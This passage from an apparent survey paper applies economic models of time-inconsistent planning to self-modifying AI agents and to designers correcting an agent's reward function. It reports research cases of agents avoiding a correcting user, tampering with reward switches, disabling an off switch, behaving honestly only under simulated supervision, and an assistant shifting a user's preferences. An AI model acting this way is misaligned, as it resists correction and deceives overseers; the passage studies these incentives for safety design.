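Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2020), in *Naivete about Temptation and Self-Control*, define naivete for whole utility functions. Their naive person expects to choose by a mixture of her present preferences and her actual later ones. In the three-path example, the first self gives periods two and three weights of 1 and 2, and the second self gives them 3 and 1. If α is the share of present preferences in the mixture, the first self expects the second to have weights of

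3 − 2α and 1 + α.

Here she uses the mixture only to predict what her second self will do, whereas a person with projection bias also uses it to judge the paths.

If α is below 3/7, she correctly predicts that her second self would take (1, 3, 0), so she stops and gets 8. If α is above 3/7, she expects (1, 1, 3), continues and gets 5. She does as well as a sophisticated planner when α is 0.42 but loses 3 units when α is 0.43. The loss jumps because the second self takes either one path or the other. Ahn and colleagues make a similar point about Strotz's model, in which the later self has no self-control and so reacts sharply to small changes in a tempting option.

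### How a small error causes a long delay

Suppose a person has to finish a task by a deadline. She bears the cost when she does it, and the later reward is the same whenever she finishes. Sarver shows that, without ordinary discounting (δ = 1), she will wait until the deadline if the cost grows each period by a factor between 1/β̂ and 1/β.

For example, let β be 0.8 and β̂ be 0.82. The task costs 1 on day 1, the cost grows by 23% a day, and the deadline is day 21. These numbers meet the condition, but they are not Sarver's.

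On day 1, the task has a cost of 1 if she does it now, while tomorrow's cost of 1.23 feels like 0.984, so she waits. She expects to do it tomorrow because she thinks her bias will then be 0.82, which would make another day's delay feel about 1% worse than acting. But tomorrow her bias is still 0.8, so she waits again. She delays 20 times in all, and on day 21 she does the task at a cost of about 63.

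A sophisticated planner with the same true bias does the task on day 1. Working back from the deadline, she finds that if she waits, her day-2 self will wait too and she will finish on day 3. On day 1, the burden of finishing that late feels like 1.21, compared with 1 for doing the task immediately.

O'Donoghue and Rabin explain such delays by a person's tolerance for delay, the longest wait she would accept rather than act at once. In this example her tolerance is one day, but she believes her later selves will have none. Without a deadline, a person delays forever if she expects her later tolerance to be at least one period shorter than it is. Tolerance is a whole number of periods, so a tiny change in β̂ can change the predicted tolerance by a full period.

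They also prove that, for any given set of tasks, a person who is close enough to sophisticated doesn't procrastinate forever. But if β̂ is above β, however small the error, there is some set of tasks on which she procrastinates forever.

A larger error can sometimes help. In another of Sarver's examples, β is 0.5 and a task costs 3, 5, 8 or 13, depending on which of four periods the person does it in:

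| Believed bias β̂ | Does the task in | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) to just below 0.615 | Period 2 | 5 |
| About 0.615 to just below 0.625 | Period 1 | 3 |
| 0.625 to 1 | Period 4 | 13 |

With β̂ at 0.62, she wrongly expects that if she waits, she will finish in period 3. The cost of 8 in that period would feel like 4 now, so she does the task at once and incurs a lower cost than a sophisticated planner. With β̂ at 0.63, she expects to finish in period 2 and ends up incurring a cost of 13.

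Other people may also exploit the planner's error. Heidhues and Kőszegi's *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control* (2010) models lenders who offer cheap credit with quick repayment and charge large penalties for delay. In a simplified version, a borrower can repay $100 next month or $124 the month after. If her actual β is 0.8 and her predicted β̂ is 0.82, she expects the delayed payment to feel like $101.68 and plans to repay on time. When the time comes, it feels like $99.20, so she delays.

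If β̂ were closer to 0.8, the lender could still set a penalty of just under 25%, so the borrower's loss doesn't shrink to zero as her error does. In the full model, a borrower who is not fully sophisticated is worse off by a definite amount, "no matter how close to sophisticated" she is. But a borrower who underestimates her self-control loses nothing.

*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) finds a similar asymmetry in tasks with many steps. It measures bias by b, the factor by which present effort feels larger than later effort, so a β of 0.8 corresponds to a b of 1.25. A sophisticated agent never spends more than b times the least effort the task requires, and an agent that overestimates its bias as b′ never spends more than b′ times that minimum. If an agent underestimates its bias, the ratio of its effort to the minimum can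 grow exponentially with the number of steps.

By this result, a planner with a true β of 0.8 who believes it is 0.78 spends at most 28% more effort than necessary. If she believes it is 0.82, she may spend 63 times as much, as in the 21-day example. These limits apply only to tasks that require effort. When agents collect rewards instead, Kleinberg and colleagues show that even a sophisticated agent may get an exponentially small share of the best total, while a fully naive one always gets at least 1/b of it.

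### When overlooking the change does little harm

Lattimore and Hutter prove a more reassuring result about the mixed policy, in which each self acts on its own best plan and ignores later changes in its weights. They measure the change from one self to the next by adding up the differences between their weights for all the steps still to come:

Δ_{k,k+1} = Σ_{i≥k+1} |d^k_i − d^{k+1}_i|.

Let *regret* be the value the first self loses, by its own weights, because later selves don't follow its best plan. If every reward is between 0 and 1, then

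regret ≤ ε + Δ_{1,2} + Δ_{2,3} + … + Δ_{t−1,t}.

The small number ε lets us ignore the distant future. For any positive ε we choose, t is the first step from which the remaining rewards are worth at most ε to the first self on average, whatever the agent does.

The three-path example shows how the proof works, although Lattimore and Hutter don't use it for this. Path (1, 1, 3) is worth 4 more than (1, 3, 0) by the first self's weights and 3 less by the second self's, so the two selves disagree by 7 about how the paths compare. The second self will abandon the plan only for a path it likes at least as much, so the first self can't lose more than the size of this disagreement.

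The difference between the two selves' weights limits how much they can disagree, and so how much the first self can lose. The weights differ by 2 for period two and by 1 for period three, a total of 3, and the rewards in those periods can differ by at most 3, so the first self can lose at most 9. It actually loses 4. Dividing the second self's weights by three lowers the limit to 5 without changing that self's choices.

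With more selves, the proof repeats this comparison each time one self hands over to the next, and each repetition adds another disagreement. The proof stops at step t, when at most ε can still be lost.

We can use the theorem to check whether an agent can safely look only a limited distance ahead. Suppose its weights are fixed to dates, so that it would otherwise be time-consistent, but it can calculate only N steps ahead and treats everything later as worth nothing. Each time it moves forward, one new step comes into view, so each Δ is the weight of that step. If the weights start at 1 and shrink by 10% a step, looking 20 steps ahead limits the regret to just over 1, out of a possible total of nearly 9. Looking 50 steps ahead limits it to less than 0.06.

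The theorem guarantees much less for the agent that waits forever because it counts only the current step and the next. Each handover changes its weights by 1, and the limit on its regret is 2. It loses 2/3, which is all it could have gained, measured by its first self's weights.

Lattimore and Hutter also show that the limit can't be much lower in general. In their example, each self ignores the reward at its own step and gives full weight to the later steps before t. The agent can start collecting a reward of nearly 1 per step, or wait one step and collect slightly more per step afterwards. By waiting, it gives up only the current reward, which it ignores, so it always waits. When t is 12 and the example's small parameter is 0.01, the differences between the weights add up to 10.02, and the first self loses 9.9, all the value it had planned to collect.

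### Small changes and small errors

The continuity theorem is consistent with the results on partial naivete because it bounds regret using the actual change in preferences, whereas β̂ reflects the planner's prediction of that change. In the 21-day example, the prediction is off by only 0.02, but the weight on each day's cost rises from 0.8 to 1 when the cost becomes immediate. These changes of 0.2 add up to 4 over 20 handovers. Since costs reach 63, the theorem guarantees only that the first self's regret is at most about 250, which is far more than the actual loss.

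That limit would be the same if β̂ were 0.81 or 1, because the formula doesn't include the belief. The theorem would give a useful guarantee only if the true β were closer to 1 or there were fewer handovers.

Even very small changes can add up if there are enough of them. Sarver, following O'Donoghue and Rabin, considers tasks whose costs and rewards have fixed upper limits. For any β below 1, however close, there is a long enough task on which a fully naive person loses almost as much as those limits allow.

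### From discount weights to utility functions

A self-modifying agent may change its whole utility function, which Lattimore and Hutter's theorem doesn't cover. Their proof does seem to extend to this case, though this is an inference and not a result from their paper. Suppose the agent discounts geometrically by γ and has a fixed sequence of utility functions, u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, with scores between 0 and 1. Let η_k be the largest difference between the scores that u_k and u_{k+1} give any history. If each self follows its own best plan, then

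regret ≤ Σ_{k≥1} 2 · η_k · γ^k / (1 − γ).

The same argument applies here. A later self abandons the plan only for something it likes at least as much, so the first self's loss can't exceed their disagreement. The factor of 2 is there because a change may raise one history's score and lower another's.

If γ is 0.9 and the utility function changes by at most 0.001 at each step, the first self's regret is at most 0.18, out of a possible total of 10. The guarantee is useless if the agent can replace its utility function with a very different one in a single step, as the chess player does. A change of 1 at the first step gives a limit of 18, which is more than the agent could lose.

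Even when the utility function drifts slowly, the limit protects only the first self, which cares little about the distant future. After 1,000 changes of 0.001 each, the agent's utility function could have nothing in common with u₁.

### Small imperfections in a self-modifying agent

A partially naive agent may fail to fix itself even when it can. Suppose an agent with a β of 0.8 could remove its present bias by a repair that lowers its utility by 100 now and raises it by 24 on every later day. Postponing the repair by a day makes the loss feel smaller by 20 and gives up a gain that feels like 19.2, so the agent waits. If it believes its later bias will be 0.82, it expects to make the repair tomorrow, because waiting another day would then make the loss feel smaller by only 18 and give up a gain that feels like 19.7. It reasons the same way each day, so it never makes the repair. This example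 applies O'Donoghue and Rabin's model to a case they don't discuss.

Tětek and colleagues compare the carelessness, mistaken beliefs and impatience discussed earlier with a fourth imperfection, a slightly wrong utility function. Each limit in the table is the most the agent can lose, on average, from a given step onward. In the examples, ε is again 0.01 and γ is 0.9.

| Imperfection | Limit on the loss from step t | Example |
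|---|---|---|
| Choices up to ε worse than the best | ε/γ^(t−1), but at most 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, 0.21 at step 30, 1.75 at step 50, 10 from step 67 |
| Utility scores wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 at every step |
| Probabilities wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 at every step |
| Discount factor γ instead of the correct γ* | About (2γ*ⁿ − 1)/(1 − γ*), where γⁿ = 1/2 | 8.5 at every step if γ* is 0.95, out of a possible 20 |

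Only suboptimal choice can make the losses grow exponentially. The other three agents choose perfectly by their own standards, so Theorem 16 applies to them. Their mistakes, especially impatience, can cause large losses, but self-modification doesn't make those mistakes worse.

Tětek and colleagues use a simple example to show how badly a careless agent can behave. One action gives a utility of 1 and the other gives 0, and each policy installs the next in a fixed series. With the numbers above, the agent could choose the better action for 66 steps and the worse one forever after. Judged from step 1, this loses less than 0.01, so the first choice counts as nearly optimal.

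The losses may also come much sooner, because the limit applies to the average loss over what the agent might observe. In a corrected version of another of the paper's examples, the agent installs a successor that fails completely after an observation that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring. The average loss is only 0.009, but if the observation occurs, the agent loses 9 immediately.

How much this matters depends on whose standard one uses. By its own discounted standard, the first self loses at most a small amount, ε, but someone affected by the agent at step 67 could lose everything. Tětek and colleagues think the affected person's standard is more relevant if designers add discounting only to make planning easier and care about the long term.

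These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every careless agent will do so badly. They keep the 2016 model's assumptions about self-modification and also assume that the same agent without self-modification would stay within ε of the best choice at every step. Without this added assumption, a single fixed policy could also act well for 66 steps and badly afterwards.

The paper doesn't cover an agent that mispredicts its successors. Such an agent would fall under suboptimal choice, because it will sometimes choose an action worth less than the best one. If it misjudges the value of each option by at most 0.005, its choice is at most 0.01 worse than the best, and the first row of the table applies.

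A small error about a successor's preferences is more dangerous because it can cause a large error about value. In the three-path example, the planner with α = 0.43 expects 9 from continuing but gets 5, so even its first choice is 3 units worse than stopping.

Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that knew about its own carelessness would be more reluctant to modify itself. In their model, that knowledge wouldn't necessarily help, since the agent would be just as careless when reasoning about it.

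## What if someone else changes the agent's reward function?

When designers can change an agent's reward function, the agent is in nearly the same position as Strotz's planner. The change comes from outside, although the agent may be able to prevent it. But in the 2016 model, the agent's utility function changes only when the agent chooses a new one.

Economists usually judge Strotz's planners by the first self's preferences, and in the three-path example foresight improves the first self's result. That standard may not suit an agent whose designers change its reward function, since they often do so because the first one was wrong. An agent that foresees the correction has a reason to prevent it, while a naive agent lets it happen.

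Such corrections are a normal part of development. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* explains that a user usually starts with a simple reward function that seems roughly right. If the user then sees the agent earn a high reward by behaving in an unintended way, they have to refine the function.

### Planning with or without the change

In the 2021 model of Everitt and colleagues, the world is in state S_t at step t, and Θ_t is the reward function in force at that step. A standard reinforcement-learning agent choosing at step k maximises the expected value of

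Σ_{t>k} R(S_t; Θ_t).

It scores each future state by the function that will then be in force, much as the hedonistic agent does, so it can gain by changing that function. A current-reward-function agent instead maximises

Σ_{t>k} R(S_t; Θ_k).

The agent scores the whole future by its current reward function. A time-inconsistency-considering (TI-considering) agent predicts its later actions as the realistic agent does, while a TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will control all its later actions and never see the later reward functions.

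*‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes a forerunner of the TI-ignoring design. One aim of its methods is a "seamless transition" between reward functions, in which the agent acts as if it did not expect the change.

Everitt and colleagues ask when each agent has an *instrumental goal* to influence its reward function, meaning that it can influence the function and would gain reward by doing so. They draw a diagram of what can affect what, then look for a path from the agent's action, through a later reward function, to the reward it is maximising. The TI-considering agent has such a path. Today's action can affect tomorrow's reward function, which affects tomorrow's action and so the later states that the agent judges by today's function. The TI-ignoring agent's calculation has no such path, because the agent assumes it will still use today's function to choose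 tomorrow's action.

The results depend on three assumptions:

1. The reward function is *private*: it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
2. It is *uninformative*: it reveals nothing about how the world responds to actions.
3. It is *state-based*: the reward for a step depends on the state of the world at that step, not on which reward function is then in force.

If all three assumptions hold, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it (Claim 2). As in the 2016 model, a harmless replacement also counts as preservation. If just the first and third assumptions hold, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function (Claim 3). The second assumption is unnecessary here because the agent plans as if its later versions will learn nothing from later reward functions.

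Together, these assumptions correspond to modification independence in the 2016 model, and each can fail in practice. If other people can read an agent's reward function, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate. If the user's corrections reveal something about the world, a TI-considering agent may provoke a correction to see how the user reacts.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the two designs with a gridworld, a small grid of cells in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step it receives

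Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

The designers want diamonds, but the initial function rewards rocks. If the agent walks over the user's cell, the user corrects the function to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent can also change the values itself by stepping on either of two other cells, each of which switches one value between −1 and +1.

| Agent | What it does to the reward function | What it collects |
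|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both values to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user and both switches | Rocks |
| TI-ignoring | Lets the user correct it and leaves the switches alone | Diamonds |

The TI-considering agent foresees that it would stop collecting rocks after a correction. It still judges by its original reward function, so it goes around the user, and this detour works as a commitment device. The TI-ignoring agent expects to go on collecting rocks whether or not it meets the user, so it sees no reason for a detour. It meets the user on its way, is corrected, and then collects diamonds.

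The agent does not seek the correction, though. If its best route to the rocks didn't pass the user, it would presumably never learn that the designers wanted diamonds.

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested a simpler version in which the reward function starts out correct. The grid contains more rocks than diamonds, and the agent can make rocks give reward by pushing a word that forms part of the reward rule. A standard agent quickly learned to do this, but a current-reward-function agent did not. The second agent collected less reward but was much better at gathering diamonds. The researchers trained it to estimate separately how many rocks and how many diamonds it could collect, and the reward rule in force determined which estimate it maximised.

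### When the naive agent does better

The three-path example shows how the ranking of naive and sophisticated agents can reverse. Suppose the agent starts with the first self's weights of 2, 1 and 2. If it continues past the first period, a user will change the weights for the last two periods to 3 and 1, unless the agent takes a detour. The detour is too small to affect the figures below.

The new weights may be a correction or a mistake. The table gives the value of each agent's path in both cases, measured by whichever reward function the designers want.

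| Agent | Path | Value if the change is a mistake | Value if the change is a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI-considering, can avoid the user | (1, 1, 3) | 9 | 8 |
| TI-considering, cannot avoid the user | (4, 0, 0) | 8 | 8 |
| TI-ignoring | (1, 3, 0) | 5 | 11 |

If the change is a mistake, foresight is worth 3 or 4 units, as it is for Strotz's planner. If the change is a correction, the agent's foresight leaves the designers 3 units worse off, even when the agent can't prevent the change. When it can't, it stops early to avoid leaving the later choice to a successor with different preferences.

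Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. In the example, the better choice depends on q, the probability that a change is a correction. If a unit of value matters equally under both functions, the naive, TI-ignoring agent is worth 5 + 6q on average, and a TI-considering agent that can avoid the user is worth 9 − q. Designers therefore do better with the naive agent if q is above 4/7, or about 57%.

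This calculation extends the published example. Its result depends on judging the agent by what the designers want, because the TI-ignoring agent still loses when judged by the original reward function.

### What the naive design costs

A TI-ignoring agent may waste effort on work that its successor will undo, such as pushing rocks into the goal area shortly before someone corrects its reward function.

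Foresight might not solve this problem for the designers. A TI-considering agent that couldn't prevent the correction would still want the rocks to stay in the goal area, so it would have a reason to wedge them where its successor couldn't move them.

The TI-ignoring agent can also cause harm that no correction can reverse. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that can start a diamond-making process that neither it nor the user can stop. The agent starts the process because its current reward function rewards diamonds, even though a later one will not. It accepts the new function, but by then the process is already running.

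A TI-ignoring agent also does not protect its reward function from accidents. If it pushes the reward word by accident in the simpler gridworld, it starts collecting rocks. It has no reason to take even a short detour to prevent this, or to change the function back afterwards.

Other people could exploit a TI-ignoring agent by offering it a tiny reward to accept a change to its reward function, just as the bonus of 0.01 leads it to accept a harmful change. In the three-path example, a TI-considering agent would demand at least 1 unit of reward to accept the second self's function, because it would then stop early and get 8 instead of 9. A TI-ignoring agent would accept any positive amount.

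Claim 3 doesn't rule out this exploit. If someone rewards the agent because its reward function has changed, the function is no longer private and the claim doesn't apply. If they reward it for an action that happens to change the function, such as plugging in an infected memory stick, the claim may still apply. The agent then has no instrumental goal to change its function, but does so as a side effect of earning the reward.

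### Which learning algorithms plan naively?

Some common learning algorithms ignore outside interference with the agent, while others learn to avoid it. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies cases where the action an agent carries out may differ from the one its policy chose. For example, a supervisor might override the action, or damage might limit what the agent can do. The reward function stays the same in these cases, so they are only indirect evidence about agents whose reward functions change.

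In their model, P(a | π, s) is the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. This probability may depend on the whole policy, so a supervisor can take into account what the agent would do elsewhere. They compare Q-learning, which assumes the best available next action, with three other algorithms:

- Virtual Sarsa values the next state by an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if the agent carries out a different one.
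- Empirical Sarsa uses the action the agent actually carries out.
- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those that earn more reward.

Without interference, the objectives behind these algorithms have the same solutions. Langlois and Everitt prove that even with interference, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learn the values that would be correct if nobody interfered. This requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state, and Virtual Sarsa's policy must also settle on the actions it values most. Empirical Sarsa accounts for interference with later actions but not with the present one. Its equations may have no solution, but if one exists, the algorithm finds it under the same conditions.

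In Strotz's terms, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa plan naively, because they value the future as if the agent will carry out its own later choices. Empirical Sarsa is closer to sophisticated planning. Langlois and Everitt don't draw this comparison.

They tested the algorithms on a task that an agent can do in simulation or in reality. Completing it honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Whichever setting the agent chooses, it ends up in the other one 10% of the time. When it enters the real setting, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3.

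Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The average rewards below follow from the payoffs, without discounting.

| Algorithm | Setting it chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Behaves honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

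An agent that chose reality and always behaved honestly would average 1.8. Evolution strategies did better by producing an agent that behaves well in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that the naive learners may be the best of the four for the supervisor, even though they earn the least reward, because they make the flaw in the reward function obvious.

Two other gridworlds show the trade-off between correction and self-protection. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can earn a small reward by drinking whisky, which makes many of its later actions random.

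| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaved well in both the off-switch and whisky environments. An algorithm that ignores interference leaves the off switch alone but fails to protect itself from the whisky. These results come from 15 training runs per algorithm, and Virtual Sarsa's behaviour around the off switch was unstable. Langlois and Everitt think its fixed learning rate probably caused the instability.

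Designers can sometimes choose what Q-learning records so that it learns to avoid the whisky while still ignoring the off switch. If it records the action the agent chose, rather than the random one it carried out, it treats drunkenness as part of the environment. This works only if the interference depends only on the current state and what the policy would do there, so it wouldn't work for the supervisor who simulates the agent in other states.

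Jan Leike and colleagues, who designed the whisky and off-switch tasks, had found that Q-learning ignores interference and Sarsa doesn't. They suggested that this was because Sarsa learns about the policy it is following, while Q-learning learns about the best one. The experiments contradicted this explanation, because virtual Sarsa also learns about its own policy but ignores interference.

The more recent screening method of Opryshko and colleagues would presumably reject some of the user's corrections, because its check does not distinguish surprising rewards caused by a fault from those that come from the user.

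### When an AI system can change what people want

So far the designers' wishes have stayed fixed while the agent's reward function changed. Carroll and colleagues consider an AI assistant whose actions can change the preferences of the person it serves. In one example, the assistant can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. At first Bob values each step with conspiracy theories at −100 and each step without them at 10. After seeing them he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and he then values a step with them at 100 and a step without them at −100. If the assistant stops showing them, he returns to his original views.

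An assistant that scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Over three steps, converting him scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone scores 30. The assistant reasons like the hedonistic agent, except that it changes Bob's preferences instead of its own.

Judging every step by Bob's initial preferences avoids this, but it can lock those preferences in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns what he wants, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he recovers his original views, it will convert him again. In Strotz's terms, the assistant binds the later Bob to the earlier Bob's plan. Carroll and colleagues note that an assistant can commit to a plan in a way people cannot, provided the user can't switch it off.

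They say an assistant that replans at each step using Bob's current preferences is "essentially identical" to a TI-ignoring agent. If Bob returns to his original views, the assistant does not interfere.

This assistant has no instrumental goal to change anyone's preferences, but it may change them as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's example of Derek, who longs to be a poet but will dislike the life once he has it. A TI-ignoring assistant encourages Derek until he becomes a poet, then stops because he no longer wants encouragement. Everitt and colleagues would find no instrumental goal here, but Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, under which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every best policy changes how the person's preferences develop.

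They compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. Under the most cautious objective, the assistant may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. In Bob's case, the assistant therefore does nothing.

The right answer may also depend on facts that the reward numbers don't include. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Bob and for another example, Diana. She is too tired to exercise and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her, but she is glad of the nudges once she has more energy. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but not want the assistant to convert Bob. No rule that uses only the rewards and the effects of each action can distinguish the two cases.

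### Learning a reward function the agent cannot influence

An agent can also treat a correction as information about a fixed goal, so that it doesn't have to choose between resisting changes and ignoring them. Everitt and colleagues call a learning process *uninfluenceable*, a term from *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, if its expected result is the same whatever the agent does. They describe two versions of such a process.

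In *direct learning*, the agent tries to maximise the reward function the designers intend. It doesn't know this function, so it uses what the user tells it as evidence. In the gridworld, an agent that trusts the user visits them as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds.

A *counterfactual* agent predicts which reward function it would have received if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and it tries to maximize that function. Suppose the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that it would then have received a function that rewards diamonds, so it gathers diamonds, even if someone has changed its actual function.

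Each agent uses one standard of evaluation throughout. Its plans may change as it learns, but this isn't time-inconsistency in Strotz's sense, because the change comes from new information. Neither agent has a later self with different preferences to overlook or restrain.

In the three-path example, a direct learner continues past the first period because this is best under either function. If it then learns reliably which function the designers want, it takes either (1, 3, 0), worth 11, or (1, 1, 3), worth 9. Its average value is 9 + 2q, where q is again the probability that the new weights are correct. For every value of q, this is at least as high as the average for either current-reward-function agent.

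This advantage depends on how well the agent interprets the evidence. Suppose it believes the user's message is a genuine correction with probability g. Following the message is worth 5 + 6g and ignoring it is worth 9 − g, so the agent ignores the message if g is below 4/7. If its designers gave it too little trust in its users, the agent could therefore resist correction as firmly as a TI-considering agent.

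The agent can't easily correct this through experience. It never observes the intended reward function, so it can't check its assumptions about how users express it, and the designers have to supply those assumptions. An agent relying on a model of ordinary user behaviour may also fail to recognise when it has tampered with the evidence. The counterfactual agent avoids this difficulty if it can learn how the user's behaviour leads to updates, but both methods may need a lot of computation.

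Under assumptions like those behind Claim 2, the only instrumental goal either agent may have for the evidence or the reward function is to make it more informative. That could still be dangerous. For instance, the agent might forcibly interrogate the user to find out what they want.

In a related approach, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) separate the collection of feedback on the agent's behaviour from the behaviour itself (*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*). They show that this gives the agent no incentive to corrupt its feedback, for a natural class of ways it could do so. The method also worked in complex three-dimensional environments.

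Uninfluenceable learning is harder to apply when people's own preferences change, because there may be no single intended reward function to learn. The counterfactual method then resembles one of Carroll and colleagues' eight objectives, which uses the preferences a person would have had if the assistant had done nothing. Under that objective, the assistant would still push Derek into becoming a poet, because he would have kept wanting to be one without its help.

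Everitt and colleagues suggest combining uninfluenceable learning with the TI-ignoring design. The agent would plan for what it might learn about its goal but ignore the possibility that someone will change the learning process, so it would have no reason to prevent such a change. If the learning process caused problems, the user could replace it with one that always returns the current reward function, which would turn the agent into an ordinary TI-ignoring agent.

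## Which theorems about sophisticated planning carry over?

Most general results about sophisticated planning carry over to agents whose whole utility function changes, but the results about saving do not.

Changing discount weights are a special case of changing utility functions, because weights can be written into a utility function, as in the three-path example. If sophisticated planning goes wrong for an agent with changing weights, it therefore also goes wrong for some agent with changing utility functions. A guarantee proved for changing weights needs a new proof for changing utility functions, because it has to cover more cases.

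### A game among the agent's selves

Economists usually analyse sophisticated planning as a game with one player for each step. Each player chooses only that step's action and judges the result by its own preferences. The solution they look for is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a policy from which no single self gains by deviating, whatever has happened so far. Let V_t(π, h) be the value that self t gives to following policy π after history h. Then π* is an equilibrium if

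V_t(π*, h) ≥ V_t(π, h)

for every step t, every history h that has reached step t, and every policy π that differs from π* only in its actions at step t.

If the game has a last step, *backward induction* finds an equilibrium. It works out what the last self would do after every history, then what the self before it would do given that answer, and so on back to the start. In a three-step version of Lattimore and Hutter's waiting problem, the agent can stop once, for a reward of 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2 or 3/4 at step 3. Each self gives full weight to its own step and the next, and none to later ones.

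- Self 3 stops, because 3/4 is better than nothing.
- Self 2 can have 2/3 now or let self 3 collect 3/4. It waits.
- Self 1 sees that if it waits, the agent will stop only at step 3, which is too late to count. It stops and takes 1/2.

Backward induction only requires each self to rank the outcomes that later selves would produce, so it doesn't depend on discounting and works equally well when the selves have unrelated utility functions.

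*The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) gives an equally general test for sophistication, which is to remove an option that the later self would not have chosen. A sophisticated planner doesn't care, because it never expected to use that option, but a naive planner may care a great deal. In the three-path example, removing (1, 1, 3) lowers the value the naive planner expects from 9 to 8, and it stops instead of continuing. The sophisticated planner expects 8 with or without that path.

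Gul and Pesendorfer prove that this indifference is the only observable sign of sophistication, provided that the planner's first preferences are coherent and each later self maximises some objective. The objectives can be anything, including ones that depend on past consumption, so the result allows for changes in the whole utility function. It assumes a finite number of periods and options, and no uncertainty. One could in principle use the test to tell a realistic agent from an ignorant one, though Gul and Pesendorfer don't discuss AI.

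### When does an equilibrium exist?

Strotz's sophisticated planner looks for the best plan that later selves will follow, but there may be no such plan. Peleg and Yaari pointed this out in 1973 and proposed looking for an equilibrium among the selves instead. Goldman's *Consistent Plans* (1980) gave sufficient conditions for such an equilibrium to exist when tastes change over time.

Gul and Pesendorfer, building on an example by Peleg and Yaari, show how a best plan can fail to exist. There are four periods, and each self gives all later consumption half the weight of present consumption. The first self picks a number γ between 0.4 and 0.8 and consumes 1 − γ. The second self can either consume 0.4, which secures 1 in each of the last two periods, or consume 1 and leave the third self to choose between γ immediately and 1 in the final period.

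If γ is above 0.5, the third self would take γ. The second self dislikes that, so for any γ between 0.5 and 0.8 it consumes 0.4 and secures the later consumption. This is worth 2.2 − γ to the first self, who therefore wants γ as close to 0.5 as possible. But at exactly 0.5 the third self is indifferent, and Strotz's rule settles the tie in the second self's favour. The second self then consumes 1, and the first self's value drops to 1.5. The first self therefore has no best choice, since 0.51 is better than 0.52, 0.501 is better still, and so on.

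If the third self took γ when indifferent, the first self could choose 0.5 and get 1.7, so an equilibrium exists here even though Strotz's best plan does not. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that this difficulty arises with more than three periods whenever consumption can vary continuously, utility is continuous and increasing, and successive selves disagree even about small changes.

Simple plans can also fail to exist. A *Markov-consistent* plan depends on the past only through its effect on the present situation, such as how much wealth is left. *On the Existence of Markov-Consistent Plans Under Production Uncertainty* (Bernheim and Ray, 1986) notes that such plans don't generally exist, and shows how uncertainty about production can make them exist when the horizon is finite.

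Lattimore and Hutter avoid the problem of endlessly improving choices by allowing only finitely many actions and observations. By their Theorem 19, an equilibrium then exists for any discount weights, even if the game never ends, as long as rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the value of the distant future shrinks towards zero whatever the agent does. This last condition holds whenever the weights have a finite sum.

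The proof cuts off all rewards after some step N, so that backward induction gives an equilibrium, and repeats this for larger and larger N. There are only finitely many ways to act in the first few steps, so some of these equilibria must agree on step 1, some of those must agree on step 2, and so on. This leads to a limiting policy. No self can gain by deviating from it, because the rewards that the cut-off removed become negligible as N grows.

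The same proof seems to work for a sequence of different utility functions, though Lattimore and Hutter don't consider this case. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the agent discounts geometrically, the distant future again adds almost nothing to the total. The agent could even choose each successor's utility function from a finite list. The game would then need a separate player for each history, since the history determines which function applies.

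An agent that can choose from infinitely many utility functions has infinitely many actions, so the proof no longer applies. But in the 2016 model of Everitt and colleagues, one can directly describe an equilibrium in which each self keeps its current utility function and takes the best action according to that function. No self gains by deviating, because no successor would serve its preferences better than one that shares them.

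This argument requires a best policy for each function. By Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 10, an optimal policy exists for any single list of weights, under the same assumptions as Theorem 19. Everitt and colleagues apply the proof of Theorem 10 to the agent's finite set of actions in the world, then add the instruction to keep the same utility function or policy. In the policy-modification version of the model, the optimal policy may not have a name, so they add a name for it to the list.

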